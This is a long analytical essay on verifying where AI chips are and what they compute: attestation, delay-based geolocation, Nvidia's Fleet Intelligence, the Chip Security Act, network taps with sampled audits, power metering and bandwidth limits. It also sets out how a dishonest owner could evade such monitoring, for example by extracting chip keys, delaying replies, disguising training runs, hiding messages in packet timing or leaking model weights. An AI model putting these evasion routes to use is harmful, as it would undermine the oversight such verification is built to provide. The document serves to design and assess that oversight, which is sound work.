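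Nobody yet knows how to reliably recognize a workload that the owner disguises. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could hide a trained model inside output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears among the inputs. The software could look for patterns that are hard to avoid in training, such as repeatedly combining updates to the model from many chips. It is unclear how well such checks would work against programmers who knew about them and could rewrite their code.

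An owner could also connect certified chips to others that keep no records. Baker and colleagues suggest that each certified chip check its neighbors' certificates before working with them. An A100 could not give a remote verifier equivalent proof, so the A100s in a mixed cluster would have to be left out or monitored some other way.

Confidential computing is closer to useful for testing models. A verifier and a company can agree on a test program, then run it in a protected environment where the verifier cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the test questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. Scher and Thiergart write that the verifier must also establish that the tested model is the one the company trained or deployed.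 Otherwise, the company could submit a safer model.

### When the owner is the suspect

Nvidia does not promise that these protections will withstand every attack by someone who has the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to a connection to record the data passing through, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

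That limit is reasonable for the cloud business. A company that took its GPUs apart to spy on a customer would risk its reputation for one customer's data. A state that wanted to evade a treaty would have more to gain, and it could keep the chips for years and destroy some while practicing. Researchers with physical access have already defeated commercial protections of this kind.

Confidential computing protects the customer's virtual machine from the operator, but a company that trains models on its own servers is both customer and operator. It can run a forbidden job inside the virtual machine without a physical attack or breaking any protection, and confidential mode will help keep the job secret. The company needs to defeat the hardware only to forge a report or to get around certificates that record what the chips are doing.

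Someone who extracted an H100's identity key could use another computer to impersonate that chip to an inspector while the real one was used elsewhere. The attacker would have to repeat this for every chip, as they would when tampering with firmware licenses, whereas a flaw in shared firmware or software could affect all the chips at once.

Such flaws are not rare. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust products. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode partly depends on these products. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands from the driver but left some of the accompanying control information exposed, which might let an attacker who controlled the server repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia. Updates can fix many such flaws if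 the owner installs them.

Physical monitoring would make attestation more trustworthy. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering and random inspections of the hardware, which would make it harder for an owner to take chips to a laboratory unnoticed. In a data center monitored this way, attestation could let a small team check the identity and firmware of thousands of chips without opening every server.

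## Checking the location of chips already in use

An H100's attestation report would look the same whether the chip was in Kuala Lumpur or in Shenzhen. A verifier can learn where the chip is by sending it a request over the internet and timing the response.

### What a delay proves

A verifier can calculate the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel to the chip and back. The chip can therefore be no more than about 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip.

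Suppose a cloud company says its H100s are in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier has a trusted server, called a landmark, in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. The cable between them might be 450 kilometers long. Light moves through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the signal needs 4.5 milliseconds for the round trip. If network equipment and the company's server add 1.5 milliseconds, the answer arrives after 6 milliseconds. The verifier does not know how much of that time the signal spent traveling, so it assumes the signal traveled the whole time at the vacuum speed of light and concludes that the chip is within 900 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at that speed.

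Slow equipment weakens the test. If it added 10 milliseconds instead of 1.5, the answer would take 14.5 milliseconds and the limit would be about 2,200 kilometers, far enough to include Hainan. The verifier could not rule out Hainan, even though the chip was in Kuala Lumpur.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply leaves its location uncertain, though AI Frontiers points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe. Satellite positioning lacks this advantage because an owner can fake GPS signals. Those signals also often do not reach chips inside a data center.

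The timed answer also has to come from the chip itself. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline informed by interviews with seven professors, explains that most accelerators cannot run the exchange, so the server's main processor does it for them. If an owner moves an H100 to Shenzhen but leaves its server in Kuala Lumpur, a verifier that times only the server will miss the move. If every timed answer must include the GPU's signature on a fresh random number, that number has to travel to Shenzhen and back, and the delay reveals the move. The chip must sign quickly, because each millisecond it takes adds 150 kilometers to the limit on how far away it could be.

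Someone who extracted the chip's key could use any computer in Kuala Lumpur to sign as that chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) therefore proposes recognizing each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Its method re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests. If it worked on millions of chips, it might also suit the A100, which has no factory key that a remote verifier could rely on. Each chip's fingerprint would have to be recorded first.

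### Accuracy, cost and the H100 demonstration

A single landmark can only place the chip within a circle around itself, but with several landmarks, the verifier can look for the region where the circles overlap. In the method that the technical outline favors, from Sheng and colleagues (2024), landmarks first measure how long signals take to travel between them over known distances. These measurements are used to draw a curve that converts delay into a likely maximum distance, with about 95 percent of the observations falling within that maximum. Each landmark then sends the chip about 20 requests and keeps the fastest response time.

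This limit is tighter than the one set by the speed of light, but less certain. An owner with a private fiber line or a satellite link might send data faster than ordinary internet traffic and make a chip look closer than it is. According to the outline, such attacks are expensive and likely to leave other traces. A state could afford them, but it still could not get an answer from Hainan to Singapore in less than 13 milliseconds. Where the forbidden country is that far away, the verifier can rely on the speed-of-light limit alone.

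According to the outline, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, or roughly 100 kilometers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another outlet. Both figures may be right, since one is a median and the other a best case. The studies covered Europe and the United States, but in regions with less developed networks, providers may route domestic traffic through another country, according to the outline. Accuracy therefore needs to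 be tested separately in Southeast Asia, where much of the smuggling takes place.

A location error of 100 kilometers hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur but matters a great deal in Seoul, which is about 50 kilometers from the North Korean border. The outline recommends extra landmarks near such borders, and perhaps satellite signals with built-in authentication as a second check.

Location verification can work on existing chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, using servers rented from Google Cloud as landmarks. The result is encouraging, but the demonstration was a weaker test than a trial against an owner who wants to cheat. A wide rollout would also need new firmware or a change of operating mode, because Hopper chips such as the H100 currently support attestation only in confidential mode.

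The cost seems modest. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That is at most $12.5 million a year, the price of roughly 420 H100s. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whose team compared timing with other ways to check a chip's location. The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing and physical inspection passed. Video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation all fell short on security. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing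 in any of them. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timing and recommends inspections to follow up on what it finds.

If a check wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, a single round of checks on five million chips would produce 5,000 false alarms to follow up. The outline suggests repeating measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist.

### Fleet Intelligence

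Nvidia has not adopted the researchers' scheme as such, but its Fleet Intelligence program has gradually turned into a location check.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service to help data centers keep their GPUs running. Customers would install a program that sent readings to a dashboard. In the announcement, Nvidia said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, as it had in response to China's complaint about the H20.

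The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data on the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network, including power use, temperature, utilization, memory errors, and driver and firmware versions. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public so that customers can see what it sends. The service also checks the GPU's attestation every day on generations that support it. At this stage, the dashboard used location mainly to group servers.

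Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on November 6 that cloud companies in that region would have to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. This was the first reported case of mandatory enrollment. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, aiming to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

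EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system estimates location from server readings and communication delays. If so, it uses the same physics as the researchers' scheme, but its security depends on how the agent ties each answer to a chip. Attestation could provide that link on Blackwell and Rubin chips, but the service can't rely on it for an H100. A dishonest H100 owner could perhaps run an altered agent that reported chips that were no longer there.

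According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia didn't say in its announcement when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the rule covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. The rule's effect on old chips depends largely on these details. Voltgrid News also calls enrollment a condition of buying chips. If so, a neocloud that already has all the chips it wants could ignore the rule.

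Companies that want more chips will probably agree to location checks. New US rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, where the reseller International Computer Concepts has a base. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of the company, who called the rules "another hurdle". But he said the company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

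### Who enrolls and who doesn't

The program's roughly 100,000 GPUs provide at most about half a percent of the world's AI computing power, which is less than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China alone.

The enrolled chips are also unrepresentative of the rest, because their owners chose to enroll or wanted something from Nvidia. A smuggler has no reason to install the program. For example, smugglers might have diverted 50,000 of a million exported chips. If a tenth of the honest owners' chips were enrolled and none of the smugglers' were, the program would cover 95,000 chips and find all of them where they should be. It would not show where the other 905,000 were, and about 5.5% of those would be diverted, compared with 5% of all the exported chips.

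Location checks also miss chips in isolated data centers, because these chips cannot respond to a landmark server or send readings to Nvidia. Many of their owners will have legitimate security reasons for staying offline. The checks miss Huawei's chips too, since Nvidia's program does not cover them and a US export rule would not apply to chips that China makes for itself.

A complete list of chips would show which ones had failed to report. If Nvidia knew the serial number of every GPU sold to foreign neoclouds and all of them had to enroll, investigators could start with the chips that never reported. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining delay-based checks with other governance mechanisms, and the technical outline lists a chip registry as one of them. Such a list is hard to compile for past sales. Feldgoise notes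 that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a front company can avoid calling itself a neocloud.

Owners also need a way to take chips off the list. A data center with 10,000 GPUs could plausibly report several hundred failures a year, and a dishonest owner could sell working chips and report them as broken. The outline would require owners to report resales and retirements. Inspectors could also ask for the broken chips.

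### What the Chip Security Act would reach

The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's voluntary arrangements with a legal duty. It would not apply to every old chip, and its wording has changed in important ways.

The original bill covered only future exports and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year and covers products "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

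The added words extend the requirement to some old chips. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 and stays there appears to fall outside the requirement, because nobody is exporting or transferring it. If its owner sells it to another Malaysian company after the requirement takes effect, or ships it to Indonesia, the requirement seems to apply. The current wording could perhaps be read to cover any chip that has ever been exported, but the more natural reading is that a new shipment or sale triggers the requirement. Old chips would then be covered only once they were sold or shipped to another country.

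Chips inside the United States would also be excluded. Most of the world's AI computing power is there, so even the broadest reading would not cover most of the chips already in use.

The March version offers more ways to check an old chip, because it lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including timing and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, presents audits as the option for data centers with no outside connection. Audits would also work for A100s. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The 2,400 chips that left Malaysia after inspectors had seen them are a good reason to take that objection seriously.

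The bill would not require chips to stop working in the wrong country. According to a clause quoted by the Action Fund, nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A failed location check would give investigators a lead, but BIS would still have to act on it, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded.

By December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense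 Bill* (2026) describes this as Scott's first public support for the measures. The final text could still cover different chips from the March version. If it keeps the one-year deadline, chips could go abroad without any mechanism until late 2027.

### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025, according to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

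Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster says the company told him privately that tracking chips is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account that Nvidia's reaction to the technical questions was "yeah, of course we can do this". By May 2025, Nvidia had also publicly acknowledged that a system for reporting chips' locations was technically feasible, and it now requires one.

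The association's objection is stronger if it concerns the whole industry, because some of the companies it represents may make chips without the keys and attestation that Nvidia's have. The association can also fairly call a timing system "untested" at scale, since nobody has run one on millions of chips whose owners might resist it. But calling it "infeasible" is hard to defend for recent Nvidia chips, at least for a check meant to find ordinary smugglers.

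Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee on December 3. Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but now acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Taken literally, her statement also covers only future exports, not the chips that left years ago.

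### Location and use

If a rule limits where chips may be, a secure timing check provides most of what a verifier needs to know about each chip that responds. Verifying an agreement about what chips may do requires much more, but knowing their location still helps. For example, a verifier who knows that a chip is in Malaysia knows which government can order an inspection. Regular checks also keep a register up to date between inspections, so that an owner cannot declare 10,000 chips, let inspectors count them and then ship them abroad unnoticed.

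The check is too coarse to show which building a chip is in. Even at CSET's best figure of 20 miles, the circle in which a chip could be covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, over four times the area of Singapore. To do much better, the verifier would have to account for every fifth of a millisecond of delay, including the time the chip takes to sign. This is a problem for the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An owner could move a few hundred chips from a monitored data center to a warehouse across town, and the chips could still pass the check.

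A chip's location also does not identify its user. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a Tech Policy Press article, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer who rents chips in Malaysia over the internet does not need to smuggle any. The Commerce Department's remote-access rules are meant to address such rentals through the companies that rent out the chips.

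Location also does not show what the chips compute. An owner could carry out a run of 10^27 operations on 79,000 H100s in their declared data centers, and every chip would pass a location check. The utilization and power readings that Fleet Intelligence collects would be more useful, because they could show that a large group of chips had been busy for months. But these readings go to Nvidia and its customers, not to a treaty body, and they would not show what the chips were computing.

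## Monitoring old chips with external devices

To learn what chips are computing, a verifier can attach equipment to the cables around them. This approach depends much less on a chip's generation than retrofitting the chip does. An A100 cannot give a remote verifier reliable attestation, but it draws electricity and exchanges data over cables just as a Blackwell chip or a Huawei Ascend does. Unlike retrofitting, external monitoring also doesn't require trust in the chip's vendor, since a power meter works without a signature from Nvidia.

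Baker and colleagues see a further advantage in separating monitoring from computing. Chipmakers design accelerators mainly for speed, but engineers could design monitoring devices for security alone and buy the parts from suppliers the verifier trusts. The owner will still worry that the devices leak trade secrets, and the verifier will worry that the owner has tampered with them. Because the devices observe a chip only from outside, Baker and colleagues think they best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

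### Copying traffic without revealing it

A network tap copies the data passing over a connection without interrupting it. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 taps to copy and time its trading traffic. In a working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes using taps to check AI data centers in rival states.

The tap would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, which are short strings computed from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secured room inside the data center. The owner does not know which hashes the verifier will pick, so it cannot prepare honest records for those alone.

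In Cankaya's approach, each state brings its own computers and watches what the other state's computers send. This avoids having to build a chip that both states trust, a problem that researchers in nuclear arms control worked on for three decades and solved only for extremely simple chips. Both states need to trust only a few simple parts, such as optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber between two cables. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

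### One request, from the user to the audit

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question, and a data center full of A100s answers it. The question arrives encrypted, and a computer at the entrance decrypts it. The question then passes through a gateway described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). The gateway replaces parts of the data packets' headers that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also evens out the packets' timing, which could carry hidden messages too.

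The A100s generate an answer, which leaves through the same gateway. The tap hashes the traffic in both directions, but it does not detect where one user's request ends and the next begins. The hashes travel along a fiber with a splitter, so the owner sees everything the verifier receives. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap is not leaking secrets through its output. The owner then stores the question, the answer, and a list of which hashes belong to which request.

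Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick one of those hashes, and the audit begins:

1. The verifier sends the hash into the secured room over a one-way link.
2. The owner supplies the stored data and the details needed to repeat the job, such as the model's weights and the software version.
3. At least three separate sets of computers, trusted respectively by the owner, the verifier and a third party, check that the data match the hash.
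4. Each set runs the model again on the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each set checks whether the job followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If all the computers agree, the room releases a minimal result, which both sides can see.

If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the owner fails the audit. If the repeated answer differs from the original, someone has to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, nothing leaves the room, and someone has to investigate that too.

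### How many records to check

Suppose the verifier checks a random fraction f of all records, and k of the records contain violations. Each violation has a 1 − f chance of escaping detection. If the violations are independent, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − f)^k.

| Violations (k) | 0.1% of records checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
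| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

Checking one record in a hundred will probably miss all of the violations if there are ten, but will almost certainly catch at least one if there are a thousand. This is useful against an owner who needs to look compliant, because a single discovery is enough to expose the owner.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a share p of the records is false, n random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, regardless of the total number of records. For example, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1 percent of records. In their example of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day, those checks would cover about one request in five million.

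Sampling also makes a low cap on training easier to enforce on known chips. Suppose an owner has a million H100s, and the verifier has a record of what each one did in every hour of the year. A training run of 10^27 operations would take up 7.9 percent of those records, so 37 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A run of 10^24 operations would take up only 0.0079 percent, but about 38,000 checks a year, or roughly 100 a day, would have the same chance of finding it.

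These figures assume that a check always recognizes a violation. If it did so only one time in ten, the verifier would need about ten times as many checks. Honest records can also fail a check because of technical faults. If faults spoiled one record in a thousand, 38,000 checks would produce about 38 false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but that cheaters could pass off violations as faults if the verifier excused every fault. The two sides would need to test the system first to learn which faults are normal, then agree on how to investigate the rest.

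### What a tap can miss

The cheapest place for a tap is on the cables between the data center and the outside world, which carry relatively little data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps there would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center. But a training run can go on for months inside the building without sending much data out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway, which aims to stop the results from leaving, does not directly prevent hidden work.

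That may be enough to keep a model's weights inside. An owner could try to get data past the tap by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model are about 810 gigabytes, which would take about 205 years to leak at one kilobit per second. Even if the weights were compressed to one bit per parameter, which Scher and Thiergart consider likely to be feasible, leaking them would take almost 13 years.

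Text is much smaller, and a page of 2,000 characters would leak in 16 seconds at the same speed. A hidden model could therefore stay in the building and still answer its owner's questions. Cankaya does not settle what hidden work would be possible at a given rate of leakage.

Taps deeper in the network would reveal more. To monitor chips that run finished models, the verifier could put a boundary around each group of a few hundred accelerators and tap only the links that cross it. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The verifier would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the fast links inside it, which Cankaya estimates would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the price of the data center.

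Some of the fast links are also hard to tap. A splitter works on optical fiber, but short connections within a rack are often copper. A tap on copper has to read the signal and send it on, or the switch maker has to build in a way to copy it. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Baker and colleagues think tapping the links between GPUs inside a server would be very difficult, partly because Nvidia's technology there is proprietary. To monitor those links, the verifier would again depend on the vendor.

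Even on a slower link carrying 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. The verifier would need to be able to decrypt those samples, so Baker and colleagues suggest that owners either share the keys in a restricted setting or leave confidential computing off during normal work. An owner who left it off could struggle to use both taps and the H100's attestation, which works only in confidential mode.

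### Power readings and repeated work

Baker and colleagues describe another method that needs no access to network traffic. The verifier measures how much computing the chips could have done, checks that the work the owner declares is real, and compares the two amounts.

Electricity meters can provide the first figure. An H100 drawing 700 watts at peak speed would do about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so a run of 10^25 operations would use nearly 2 gigawatt-hours. If the chips used only half of that, the run almost certainly did not take place on them. The verifier should treat this limit as approximate and allow a margin, since a chip can do more operations per joule when it runs more slowly.

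The verifier checks the declared work by repeating random parts of it on trusted computers. For a training run, the owner hands over saved copies of the model from different stages. The verifier picks two neighboring copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later copy. For a finished model, the verifier runs the model again on randomly chosen questions and compares the answers.

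The comparison can be imprecise. Suppose 10,000 H100s are busy for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner shows that they did a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. But the verifier cannot rule out that the owner's software was more efficient. At 50 percent, the run would take only about 5.6 million chip-hours, and the other 1.6 million could have gone into more than 2 × 10^24 operations of hidden work. That much hidden work would hardly matter under a cap of 10^27 operations, but it is more than twice a cap of 10^24.

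Better estimates of what software can achieve would narrow the gap. The verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Finer measurements help too, but they need more equipment. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data center, whereas measuring each chip separately may require altering every server. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

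A dishonest owner could also exaggerate how much work the chips did, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice or by submitting code full of calculations the chips never did. Or the owner could submit training code that copies in finished weights disguised as data. Baker and colleagues suggest defenses such as searching for duplicate jobs, requiring training to start from verifiably random weights, and testing whether each saved model remembers the data it has just seen. Researchers have tested some of these defenses only in limited experiments, and nobody has shown that they would stop every trick.

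### Why a repeated job can give a different answer

Rerunning an honest owner's work may not give exactly the same result, mainly because of rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the chip cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU running thousands of calculations at once may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can eventually change a word in a model's answer.

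If the verifier had to accept small differences, an owner could hide information in them. If it accepted none, honest owners would fail audits. Baker and colleagues list six causes of differences in the output of finished models and a remedy for each:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness in choosing words | Record the starting number of the random generator |
| Models that process a question differently depending on the others in its batch | Repeat the whole batch |
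| Rounding that depends on the order of operations | Use whole-number arithmetic, or fix the order |
| Results too large for the number format | Use a rule for overflow that gives the same result in any order |
| Different rounding rules | Agree on one rule |
| Rare hardware errors | Repeat the calculation |

Whole-number arithmetic may require owners to convert their models. Cankaya proposes instead using software that could reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware. The owner would have to record the chip type, exact weights, software versions, how work was divided among chips and the size of each batch. The owner would also have to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, but the software is an early version not built for speed. Another method, DiFR, allows small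 differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer.

### Sealed servers and slower links

The sealed enclosure described earlier is the retrofit form of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Its secure processor could monitor a chip by saving snapshots of its memory and comparing them with the declared job, and could also control which other chips the chip communicates with. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure could destroy the chip.

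The enclosure could also block forbidden work, so it would still protect against misuse if the owner moved the server to a secret site. This is a significant advantage over a tap, which stays behind on the cable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, as Petrie does for licenses. Repairs would be a problem, because at the failure rate of Meta's larger A100 cluster, 12,500 servers would have about 80 failures a day. Many would not require opening a server, but the enclosures would need a safe way to let technicians in.

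Scher and Thiergart also work out in detail how limits on bandwidth could prevent large training runs. Chips would sit in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links would hinder training across groups, which involves sending updates for the whole model back and forth, but the chips could still answer questions because that involves sending only text.

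For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group would need to send 131 gigabytes a second during ordinary training but receive only 85 kilobytes a second to answer questions. Newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often, which might cut the training figure 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still allow normal use while making training about 100 times slower even with these methods.

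At that speed, loading the model would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. An owner might use those transfers to combine updates from different groups. But this model would go through about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, and the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite tested no more than 500 steps between updates, so training this way would probably be very inefficient.

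Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code or weights, though they would need to rule out hidden radio links. The limits would enforce a high cap on computation much better than a low one. A single group of 128 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, enough to break a cap of 10^24 without communicating with any other group. A run of 10^25 operations would need more than six groups working together for a year. The limits would also do little to slow a project that spent most of its computing power on generating training data with an existing model, because that work resembles ordinary use.

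### How close the equipment is to working

Much of the technology exists separately, but there is no complete system yet.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Optical taps | Commercial products | Proof that they work on the fastest links in AI clusters |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | A prototype on a reprogrammed network switch | A version built into simple, fixed circuits |
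| Gateway that sends only hashes | A 2026 design | A demonstration device |
| Exact repetition of a job | Software tested on a small model | A faster version |
| Secured audit room | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version for AI that both sides accept |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying optical taps and has begun experiments in verifiably wiping a machine's memory. The verifier would fill the memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it back. Correct responses would show that the memory had no room for a hidden model.

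Cryptography might eventually replace the audit room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the data. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That could already be fast enough to be useful if only a random sample of requests is proved. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance.

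Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $30,000 H100, those limits are $3,000 and $300. At 1 percent, equipping four million H100s would cost $1.2 billion, while replacing them would cost $120 billion. The 10 percent target seems realistic, but taps inside the network could use up the entire 1 percent budget, leaving nothing for audit rooms and guards.

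Cankaya also aims for deployment to take weeks or months, which is plausible only for installing equipment that engineers have already developed and tested. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that preparing bandwidth limits would take less than two years, about as long as developing the sealed enclosures.

Some of the remaining problems are harder than building the devices. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use tapped traffic between chips to prove that a cluster ran only the declared code. Cankaya has not settled how to install and power the taps securely, or how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state could not block. The audit room has to be even more secure than the rest of the data center, because it contains both the verifier's computers and the owner's secrets.

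### Data centers the verifier does not know about

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the system fails if a government and its companies can secretly build a data center. Cankaya agreed, calling this a very important problem that must be solved first, but left it out of the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues has the same limit.

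The reply is reasonable for an engineering proposal, but untraced chips could still be used to violate an agreement. In the sampling formula, f is zero for a data center the verifier has never found, so the chance of escaping detection is 100 percent no matter how many violations occur there.

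## Chips that cannot be retrofitted: declaring, concentrating and retiring them

Some old chips will stay unverified even if every retrofit works as planned. A rack of A100s in a university basement may not justify its own taps and audit room, and a state may distrust a rival's chips no matter what equipment surrounds them. In these cases, a verifier has to control the chips themselves.

The mildest option for chips that cannot be retrofitted is declaration, in which owners report how many chips they have and where, and inspectors count them. States can also move chips to monitored sites, where one set of guards, cameras and power meters covers thousands of chips. They can restrict how chips connect, and Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between groups of 128. Owners can also exchange old chips for verifiable ones. Destroying the chips is the only option that removes the need for repeat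 inspections.

### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues published the fullest proposal, a draft treaty, in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft therefore allows far fewer unmonitored chips than an agreement meant only to buy time would.

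The treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if a network lets them work on a job together. Two DGX H100 servers (16 chips) in a building would be exempt, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips under the treaty. The memory limit makes the treaty stricter for older chips. About 50 A100s would stay within the computing power limit, but 17 of the 80-gigabyte version would exceed the memory limit.

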